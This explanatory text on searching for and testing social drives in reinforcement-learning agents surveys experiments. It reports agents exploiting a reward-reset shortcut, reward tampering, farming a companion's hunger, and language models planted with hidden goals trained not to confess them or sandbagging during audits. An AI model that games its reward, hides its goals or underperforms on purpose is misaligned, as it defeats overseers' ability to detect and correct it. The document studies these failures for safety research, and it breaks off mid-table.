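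An experimenter could sensibly start in a MiniGrid room with one companion, one piece of food and a window, and check within a day that the penalty appears at the right moments. The full test might then compare agents with and without the drive, each with companions that can and can't repay them. Ten runs of each combination, 40 in total, would take about 35 hours on one graphics processor at the published speed. That would rise to about two weeks if the agent has to recognise its companion in images and images slow this game down as much as they do the original Craftax. The same number of steps in Minecraft would take more than two years.

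## Searching for drives automatically and testing them on unseen tasks

The sympathy drive in the last example subtracts 0.1 points from an agent's reward for each step on which it thinks its companion is starving. That number is a guess, and a smaller penalty might do nothing, while a larger one might make the agent give away food until it dies. An experimenter can replace hand-tuning with a program that trains agents on many candidate drives and keeps the one whose agents do best on the designer's objective. Evolution selected animals' drives in roughly this way, keeping those that helped the animals reproduce.

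### One search inside another

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a formal definition, the optimal-reward framework:

best reward = the r that maximises the average of F(life of an agent that learns from r)

The average is over environments drawn at random from a range the experimenter chooses. The fitness function F scores the agent's whole life. In a drive test, F would measure the designer's objective, such as how long the companion stays fed. The agent learns only from r and never sees F.

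*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes two nested searches. In the inner search, an agent starts out ignorant and spends its life learning to earn reward from r. The outer search scores several such lives with F, averages the scores, and tries another r. The reward can include whatever stays the same across environments, such as the fact that water is useful, but the agent has to learn whatever varies, such as where the water is.

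The outer search takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs complete training runs. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions on a six-by-six grid, testing each in 200 environments with lives of 10,000 steps. That is 108 billion steps for each combination of learning settings, which would take about three days on one graphics processor at the published training speed for Craftax-Classic and more than 25 years in Minecraft.

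A smaller search in the 2009 paper shows what one can gain. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counts only the steps on which the agent isn't hungry, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Out of 3,240 reward functions, the best gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

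A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 points per step for being thirsty, although water contributes nothing to fitness directly. Every reward function that beat the best eating-only one had some thirst penalty of this kind. But some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent rarely ate. A person might have thought of rewarding water, but would have had trouble guessing a penalty of 0.04.

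The best drive also depends on the agent's weaknesses. In another experiment, a simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and a new worm appeared elsewhere each time it ate. The bird couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's location. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, compared with 61 for a bird that moved at random. With the best reward function, which put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird had not done recently, it ate 409. The novelty reward made up for a weakness in the bird's planner, which kept no record of the corridors it had just checked, so the bird kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

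Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for such limits. This complicates any plan to find a drive in small agents and put it into an AGI. A bird with a good memory might need much less of the novelty reward, and a search that used only forgetful birds would not show that.

The outer search can run without a central program. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit a reward function from their parent, learn from it, and reproduce or die depending on their age and energy. Rewards that help the population grow should spread. This is closer to how animals evolved, but the experimenter no longer chooses F.

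### Metoyer's search over twelve numbers

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a drive found by automatic search also helps on a task not used in the search. The experiments used only MiniGrid tasks, with one held-out task and one learning algorithm, an actor-critic method called PPO.

Each candidate reward has four needs, which respond to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing the state of a door or opening a box. The events are generic, so picking up a ball counts as much as picking up the key. As in Metoyer's earlier design, every need starts an episode at 0.5, and the reward at each step is the fall in the drive. Each need now has three adjustable numbers:

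new need = need + refill − relief × event, kept between 0 and 1

drive = sum of weight × need²

An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 otherwise. Events with negative weights reduce the drive reward. The agent receives this reward in addition to the reward for finishing the task. Four needs, each with a weight, a relief value and a refill rate, give twelve numbers to search over.

Metoyer used two training tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup. In UnlockPickup, the agent must unlock a door and pick up an object. A fixed rule excluded four other tasks that were too easy or too hard for agents without a searched drive. The held-out task was KeyCorridor, which has several doors. The agent must open the side room that holds the key and then the locked door in front of its target.

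One search tried 120 random candidates. The other used CMA-ES, which draws a small batch of candidates, scores them, and draws the next batch near the best ones. This search ran for 12 batches of ten. Three agents trained on each task with each candidate, for about two million steps per agent, which makes 1,440 runs for the 240 candidates. Retesting the finalists took another 120 runs. The score is the success rate averaged over all of training, so an agent that learns early scores higher than one that learns late, even if both eventually solve the task every time.

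Before the search produced any results, Metoyer posted the code, the list of random candidates, the rule for choosing winners and the planned statistical tests in a public, timestamped repository, so he could not choose the tests afterwards to suit the results.

### The finalists on fresh seeds

Metoyer retrained the top three candidates from each search with ten new random seeds per training task.

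| Search method | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random one, but on fresh seeds the order was completely reversed. Some drop in score is expected, because a candidate at the top of a noisy ranking has usually been lucky. If 100 candidates are equally good and luck changes their scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.125 too high on average. But this selection effect can't explain why all three random finalists scored higher on fresh seeds. Metoyer suggests that the difference between the sets of seeds may have contributed, but did not test this.

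From each search, Metoyer kept the candidate with the best score on fresh seeds. The table compares these two rewards with three others, using 20 new seeds for each reward and task.

| Reward | KeyCorridor (held out) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Random-search winner | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Task reward alone | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
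| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

The reward that won the CMA-ES search clearly helped agents on KeyCorridor, a task not used in the search, but only 4 of 20 learned to solve it reliably. All 20 agents with the hand-designed needs did, but Metoyer had set those needs to respond only to the right events for that task, picking up a key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where the needs responded to generic events, agents with them did much worse than agents with either searched reward.

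The CMA-ES winner's parameters may explain the gap on KeyCorridor. The agent earns 0.16 points for its first pick-up in an episode, 0.24 for its first drop and 0.10 for its first door or box, but nothing for later ones, because those needs never refill. In KeyCorridor, the first door may well be the wrong one. In the hand-designed version, the need to open the locked door keeps growing until the agent opens it. Metoyer offers this explanation as an untested guess, since the two rewards differ in both their events and their refill rates. Giving the CMA-ES winner a door need that refills would be an easy way to check.

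In this case a good detector helped more than tuning. But a programmer can't hard-code a detector for a friend's distress the way Metoyer hard-coded one for the locked door. Metoyer's fitness score also measured success at the task, so the experiment tests whether drives help agents learn, but doesn't show what the agents came to value.

### Predictions that missed

Metoyer had registered nine predictions that the CMA-ES winner would beat another reward on some task, and seven came true. The other two were that it would beat the random-search winner on the training tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup. It scored slightly lower on DoorKey, and its lead of 0.055 on UnlockPickup could easily have been chance. One reward from each search is not enough to rank the search methods, but the result shows that a sophisticated search needs to be compared with a random one.

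Random search may have kept up because only a few choices mattered. The better candidates tended to have positive weights on pick-ups and doors and no refill on either. A random draw has all four features about one time in 16, so 120 draws should include seven or eight such rewards. Random search would probably do much worse if there were a hundred parameters and they all mattered.

### A shortcut that the search never included

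MiniGrid agents have a "done" action that normally does nothing in these tasks. Metoyer changed it to set all four needs to zero and trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner. Taking this action on the first step earned about 0.64 points, the most this reward can provide in an episode. Because that number was positive, Metoyer predicted under the locked protocol that learning would collapse.

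The average score fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to 4. Agents trained with no drive had scored 0.286 on DoorKey, although with different seeds. An earlier study by Metoyer found the same kind of failure in a hand-designed reward.

The agents with the reset gained little from it. They earned an average of 0.637 points from the drive per episode, compared with 0.592 for the agents without it. They could have earned both rewards by pressing the reset once and then solving the task. They didn't, probably because picking up the key and opening the door no longer earn anything from the drive after a reset. The agent has already collected all the points meant to guide it to the goal, and it rarely learns the task from the task reward alone.

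The agents' behaviour fits this reading better than it fits addiction. They pressed the reset unusually often early in training, but in the last tenth they pressed it on only 7.9 per cent of steps, compared with 14.3 per cent for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. Their choices overall were still close to random. Metoyer had planned to call the result "wireheading-like" if the score fell far enough and the agents pressed the reset more than once per episode. Both conditions held, but Metoyer admits that the second was too weak, since an agent pressing at random would also meet it in a long episode.

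### Rewards that suit only one learner

Metoyer used the same PPO settings throughout, so the searched rewards may have succeeded partly because of those settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues call this reward overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). A reward is overfitted to an algorithm and its settings if another reward does worse with them but better across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

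They returned to the world of food and water and trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, changing either the learning rate or the discount factor γ. The rankings of the reward functions changed greatly between settings, which suggests that a reward that is good for one learner may not be good for another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions, agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

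With only ten runs per reward function, chance must account for some of this disorder, but some of the differences were real. One reward function adds 0.1 points on each step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and subtracts 1 point otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, its agents scored an average of about 94,000 when γ was 0.8 and about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Another reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with a second. When Booth and colleagues ran that comparison 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large but smaller than before, as one would expect because they had picked the most extreme case to repeat.

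Tuning by hand leads to the same problem. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this world, and most of them overfitted. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Sixteen of the 30 final rewards were wrong in some layout, meaning even a perfect learner would not have done what the designer wanted.

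One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The best strategy was then to stay by the water and keep drinking. A hungry agent earns 0.3 points on most steps there, while an agent that sets out for food risks getting thirsty far from water and losing a point per step on the way back. The participant had ranked the situations sensibly but had not added up the rewards over time. A programmer could easily make the same mistake with a social drive, for instance by giving a small reward for standing near a companion and a larger one for helping it.

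Booth and colleagues studied only one small world, and the problem may be more or less severe in others. But a drive meant for brain-like AGI has to work with a learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet, so even moderate overfitting would be serious.

### Learned rewards that carried over

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) gives some reason for optimism. Its reward function is a neural network that receives the agent's whole history so far. The agent's learning rule is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed what the agent learned, and how many task points it would then have earned, instead of trying candidate rewards one by one. Doing this for a whole life of thousands of updates would take too much computation, so the program looks only a few updates ahead and uses a second network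 to estimate the rest.

In one grid world, the agent could visit three objects, A, B and C, whose values changed from one life to the next. B was never worth having, C was never harmful, and A could be very good or very bad. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in their first few episodes, avoid B, and then keep returning to whichever of A and C had turned out better. In another world, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, and the learned reward began to discourage visits to the object the agent currently preferred a few episodes before the swap.

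Zheng and colleagues then used the reward from the three-object world to train different kinds of agents. It still helped when they reversed the directions of the movement actions, added diagonal moves, or replaced the actor-critic learner with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action. The reward transferred because it depended on changes in the agent's situation, whatever action caused them. Methods that transfer a trained policy were in some cases at least as fast on the original agents, but they did badly when the directions were reversed.

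This doesn't contradict Booth and colleagues, because Zheng and colleagues showed that a reward learned with one algorithm can be useful to another, not that it is the best reward for both. The agents also faced the same kind of world as before, and a reward tuned to a swap after 250 episodes has no obvious use where swaps come at other times. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) reports similar limits. Its learned rewards worked on new versions of tasks such as closing a door or pressing a button, but the method needs training tasks that share structure with the test tasks. A neural network is also much harder to inspect than Metoyer's twelve numbers, from which one can calculate by hand that a reset earns 0.64 points.

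### How to run a search for a social drive

A search needs three separate sets of seeds: one for the search, one for choosing among the finalists, and one for measuring the winner. The third set is needed because choosing the best finalist again favours lucky ones. Metoyer's random-search winner averaged 0.632 on the training tasks when it was chosen and 0.581 in the final evaluation. The CMA-ES winner barely changed, from 0.596 to 0.593, and ended up slightly ahead.

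The tasks should differ in what the agent has to do. DoorKey and UnlockPickup both require the agent to get a key and open a door, and the CMA-ES winner seems tuned to that sequence. Metoyer recommends adding tasks with several doors and distracting objects. A search for sympathy could include one companion that asks for food, one that shows hunger without asking, and one that is full and would be harmed by more food. In the held-out task, the companion might be locked in a room, so that the agent has to open a door instead of handing over food.

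The search should use at least two learning algorithms, preferably one that plans and one that doesn't. Booth and colleagues suggest tuning the reward together with the algorithm, which makes sense if the goal is the best possible agent today. To find a drive that still works when the algorithm changes, a researcher could instead score each candidate by its worse result across the two algorithms, and keep a third algorithm for the final test.

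These precautions multiply the number of runs. The provider billed about $29 for all three stages of Metoyer's project, but MiniGrid is unusually cheap to run. At 52 minutes each, the same 1,560 runs in Craftax-Coop would take eight weeks on one graphics processor, and adding a second algorithm would roughly double that time. Searching in a small world and testing only the few best candidates in a rich one is more practical.

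The search should also include known exploits. Metoyer's formula can produce rewards that make the reset unattractive. For example, pick-ups could have a weight of 0.5, doors 0.4, new views 0 and drops −1. One pick-up would empty the pick-up need and one door would empty the door need, while drops would not affect theirs and no need would refill. The first pick-up then earns 0.125 points and the first door 0.1. Pressing the reset at the start loses 0.025 points, because it also empties the need with the negative weight, and pressing it later loses more. Nobody has tested whether agents learn well from this reward, but a search that included the reset would have been more likely to favour rewards like it. Including known exploits would protect the agent only against resets and similar tricks that somebody had thought of, which is one reason researchers also generate adversarial environments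 automatically.

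## Finding out what the trained agent values

We can't tell from Metoyer's success rates what the agents were trying to do, because several goals can earn the same reward. The mouse in the first corridor always found its food at the right-hand end, so it could earn every point by seeking food or by going right. More training in that corridor would never show which goal it had learned. To find out, the experimenter has to change the environment so that the two goals lead to different behaviour.

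### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in deep reinforcement learning. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

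An agent like this still picks up many coins by accident. A later preprint, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with 200 million training steps, and its agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Tests of a social drive need the same comparison with a baseline, since an agent that drops food at random will sometimes feed its companion.

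Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still acts as though it has a goal. On a small grid, they compared how well two explanations fitted the agent's path:

goal misgeneralization = low reward in the new environment, and p(path | an agent with some goal) > p(path | a device with no goal)

When an agent walked to the square where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that got stuck because its starting square had changed, which was a failure of ability.

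Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese was originally always in the top-right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese appeared over quite a large region during training. Experimenters therefore can't rely on a standard amount of variety. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that automatically searching for training environments that reveal the problem also helps.

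### Separating features that went together

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that the preference for colour over shape was arbitrary. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and retraining them with only a different random seed could change what they preferred.

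In a much broader test, described in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes, each containing one object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents were trained on a single goal, and the other 96 were then trained on a second goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 runs per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training. These agents' choices usually depended more on shape than on colour.

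They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In a simplified version, each colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its two features. Training on an object raises both features equally until the sum reaches a fixed level, say 4. Consider an agent that learns to seek red crosses and then red rings:

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
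| After training on red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on red rings | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Red rings were already worth 2 when the second stage began, because they were red, so the two features shared only the missing 2 points. This agent should now prefer a black cross to a black ring, although it was last rewarded for reaching rings. Brown and Young observed all three effects in the real agents: values from the first stage persisted, shared features became stronger, and a feature that already had value kept new ones from gaining much. Order mattered fairly little, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted preferences nearly as well. Each agent also had only one random seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

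For a social drive, the experimenter would list which features occurred together in training. If the companion was always red and nearby, and always noisy when hungry, the agent might be feeding anything red, nearby or noisy. The test should offer the agent a choice between a quiet, hungry figure and a noisy, well-fed one, and similar choices should separate hunger from color and distance.

### Putting a price on each option

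Knowing which of two things an agent prefers doesn't tell us how strongly it prefers it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C 73 per cent of the time, A's score is 2 higher than C's, so the agent should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. When the researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the rest, although nothing in training had required the agents to be this consistent.

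An experimenter can find an exchange rate between two drives by increasing what the agent must give up to choose one option until it chooses each option half the time. Suppose a forager must choose between feeding a starving companion and taking a pile of meals for itself. Each meal it takes earns 0.5 points immediately. Feeding the companion prevents a penalty of 0.1 points per step for 40 steps, or 4 points in all, so the forager should apparently give up as many as eight meals.

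If it gives up only three or four, the experimenter might conclude that it cares less about the companion than the reward function pays it to. But with a discount factor of 0.95, the prevented penalty is worth only

0.1 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 1.74 points

which is about three and a half meals. The forager's choice would then be exactly what its reward function taught it. A rate of one meal, or of twenty, would suggest that it had learned something else. The experimenter should repeat the test with the forager full and hungry, because homeostatic rewards change with need.

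Inconsistent choices are harder to interpret. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes discusses a diner who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and ends up with the pizza he started with. He seems to be wasting his money, but perhaps he doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. Similarly, an agent might care about the act of giving food but not about whether anyone ends up fed.

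### Making an outcome worthless

Psychologists can test whether an animal is working for an outcome or repeating a habit. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food worthless to the rat by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. They then bring back the lever without any food, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. A rat that still presses as often as before is probably acting out of habit.

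Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

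The agent may have come to value keys for themselves. It may also never have learned to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, since it had never had surplus keys. A proper devaluation test has to ensure the agent knows the outcome is worthless. The experimenter could let the forager watch the companion learn to live on grass while the forager is unable to give food, then stop the forager's learning and let it give food again. A forager that wants the companion fed should keep its food, while one that values giving should continue giving it away.

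This test works only if the agent can predict the results of its actions, as the rats that suddenly needed salt seemed to predict its taste. The experimenter should therefore first devalue something simple, such as one of two foods the agent itself eats. If the agent keeps working for the devalued food, we could not learn anything about sympathy from the companion test.

### Switching off the drive

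Experimenters can also delete the drive from the reward function after training and see which behaviour remains. The agent has to keep learning while its helpfulness goes unrewarded, because deleting the drive usually changes nothing in an agent that has stopped learning. The reward function affects behaviour only through learning, except in an agent that applies its drives directly to its predictions, as the salt-deprived rats seemed to.

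With the corridor's learning rule and a learning rate of 0.1, the value of feeding the companion falls to about 35 per cent of its original level after ten unrewarded attempts and 4 per cent after thirty. A forager that still feeds its companion after hundreds of attempts probably has another reason, such as the stone it gets in return. Agents that never had the drive should train in the same world for comparison.

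Behaviour can also persist because the agent never has an experience that would correct it. The closest evidence comes from Brown and Young, who removed the reward for the first goal in a second stage of training. Their agents kept some of their old preferences, but the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so the agents had no chance to learn that the old one was now worthless. An experimenter who removes a sympathy drive should therefore keep the companion in the world and make sure the agent still meets it. The length of training after the removal also matters, because too much or too little can distort the agent's values.

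### Reading the goal inside the network

An experimenter can inspect an artificial network, and so might try to find its goal directly. Langosco and colleagues found that the value function, a seemingly obvious place to start, can mislead. Their CoinRun agent had a separate actor and critic. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic still gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

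The critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. In this type of agent, the critic doesn't affect behavior after training. A brain-like agent that uses its value function to compare plans should be easier to predict from its critic, though this also needs testing.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze agents that had learned to find cheese near the top-right corner. They first studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Using three distances as well raised the accuracy to 82.4 per cent, so the agent's choice depended partly on the layout. It was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line,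 even when the walking distance was the same. An experimenter who measures how much an agent values a goal by how far it will walk to reach it should therefore keep the straight-line distance constant.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 out of 128 channels that tracked the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mostly, but not only, information about the cheese.

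The team then changed only one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, setting a number in one channel to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze as though cheese were there. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have contained other, undiscovered cheese-seeking circuits. Erasing the known channels would therefore not have reliably removed the goal.

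### How far to trust a probe

Researchers often use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activity. Like agents, probes can pick up the wrong feature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but failed on simple negations. They may have been tracking something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

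A probe that reads a property accurately doesn't prove that the network uses it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) studied a language model that had to recognise hazardous cases. Probes could tell hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, scoring up to 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To correct the model's mistakes, the researchers pushed its activity in a direction that separated the hazards it caught from those it missed. This fixed 5 of 79 missed hazards but spoiled 5 of 65 correct detections. A push of the same strength in a random direction fixed 7 and spoiled 7. A push ten times as strong fixed 19 and spoiled 4.

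A probe can score significantly above chance even when removing the direction it finds has no effect on behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for an internal direction linked to language models giving in. In one model, the direction scored 0.632, well above chance, but removing it had no effect. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 in a third reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but these results are a good reason to test a probe by intervening on the direction it finds.

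Interventions work well in some small agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to insert plans into an agent that pushes boxes around. In the last layer, inserting a new route for the agent succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random probes. For a box's route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. Without the random probes for comparison, readers might credit the method with successes that almost any disturbance would produce.

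A goal may be present even when a probe doesn't find it. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that a property can't be read linearly at that point in the network. The agent may also have no stored goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directed behaviour can come from an agent's interaction with its environment. For example, a mouse whose only rule is to step right will reliably find food that lies to its right, though no part of the mouse represents food.

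Probes may be more useful for checking an agent's beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a language model's internal map of a grid, because an agent can miss its goal by acting sensibly on a mistaken map. If a forager walks past a starving companion, it would help to know whether the forager had noticed the companion was starving.

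### Planting a goal on purpose

Before trusting any of these tests, an experimenter should try them on an agent whose goal is already known, as a positive control. Researchers do something similar with language models by training models to have known flaws, called model organisms. In a blind audit, investigators look for the flaw without being told what it is.

In a 2025 study, three out of four human teams found a planted objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. Their AI investigator had ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if one was correct.

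| Investigator | Models | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | One model | 3 of 4 teams |
| One AI investigator | The same model | 13% |
| Many AI investigators, pooling their findings | The same model | 42% |
| AI investigator with ordinary chat only | 56 models | 35.5% |
| The same, with its best extra tool | 56 models | 58.0% |
| Average over tools, easiest kind of training | 14 of the 56 | 51.3% |
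| Average over tools, hardest kind of training | 14 of the 56 | 22.2% |

The best extra tool used a second model to write many unfinished texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity helped with some models but hurt with others. One that pushed models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator. Anthropic, by contrast, found interpretability tools important for solving its single challenge, so a tool that works on one planted goal may not work on another.

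These success rates limit how much reassurance a clean result can give. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of having a hidden goal, and a test finds 35.5 per cent of such goals and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of a hidden goal only to 39 per cent. Real tests also raise false alarms, so some of the agents tested should have no planted goal. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), a model with nothing planted often invented a hidden goal when pressed to name one.

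It also matters whether investigators already know what the agent values when they test a method. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether investigators could spot models that underperform on purpose, but it had only one team and ten models, too few to estimate a detection rate. Several methods looked promising once the team knew the answers, but the study's researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked blind.

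How a goal is planted can also change the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 models that each followed a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. The original training had damaged the models' ordinary conversation and reasoning. The models whose general abilities recovered most also became easier to read with one interpretability tool. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a planted behaviour appears when its trigger is present and only then, and that the model is still normal in other respects. Sheshadri and colleagues note that goals planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

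Planting a goal in a small agent takes little effort, but rewarding an agent for something doesn't guarantee that the agent will value it. An experimenter who wants an agent that values coins has to put coins all over the level and then confirm that the agent follows them. Agents with planted goals should also be about as competent as ordinary agents. A colleague who doesn't know which agents are which can then run the tests.

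### Helping, or being seen to help

Byrnes distinguishes two social drives in people. Sympathy Reward responds to a friend's happiness or suffering, and Approval Reward responds to the admiration of friends and idols. Suppose a foraging agent has a simple version of each. It earns points when a hungry companion eats food that the agent dropped down a chute, and additional points when a villager sees the agent drop the food. In training, the chute always works and the villager always watches, so every gift earns both rewards.

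To separate them, the experimenter stops the forager's learning and varies whether the chute works and whether the villager is there. Only the forager can see when the chute is blocked. It has already learned what a blockage does, because the chute that delivers its own food sometimes jams. The table gives invented results, in gifts per 100 opportunities.

| Situation | Likes helping | Likes being seen to help | Forager tested |
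|---|---|---|---|
| Chute works, villager watches | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Chute works, nobody watches | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Chute blocked, villager watches | 10 | 90 | 40 |
| Chute blocked, nobody watches | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A working chute adds 52 gifts whether or not the villager is watching (92 − 40 and 60 − 8). A watching villager adds 32 whether or not the chute works (92 − 60 and 40 − 8). This forager seems to value both helping and being watched, but helping more. The two middle columns should come from positive controls, which are foragers trained on one drive alone in a world where the chute and the villager vary independently.

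The experimenter needs to look at each forager separately. If half of a group liked only helping and the other half liked only being seen, the group averages would be 90, 50, 50 and 10, as if each forager had both motives. If a forager gives 90 times in the first situation and about 10 times in each of the others, it might want admiration for help that really works, or it might not recognise any situation that differs from training.

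An agent that can imagine being admired could pass this test without being sympathetic. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests that people get a faint version of Approval Reward, perhaps thousands of times a day, just by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. He thinks this is sometimes what we call pride. A proud forager would feed its companion even with nobody watching, just as a sympathetic one would. To tell them apart, the experimenter could let the forager learn that the villager now admires hoarding, and then leave it alone with the companion. A proud forager should start keeping its food, while a sympathetic one should go on giving it away.

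## Testing whether agents exploit the detectors behind a drive

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands, although it looks little like a gull. A crude detector for redness and contrast works well enough in a nest because chicks don't encounter such rods there.

Rats can get a reward without any such detector. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats trigger a pulse of current by pressing a lever. The lever gave them neither food nor anything that looked like food. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) report in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the rats quickly became addicted to pressing, even forgetting to eat and sleep.

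An artificial agent can exploit a drive in both of these ways. It can also keep repeating a real event that no longer does any good. The table shows all three exploits for a drive that rewards an agent each time a hungry companion eats.

| Exploit | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Farming a real event | The agent takes food away from the companion until it is hungry, then feeds it again | The companion really eats, but it is hungry as often as before |
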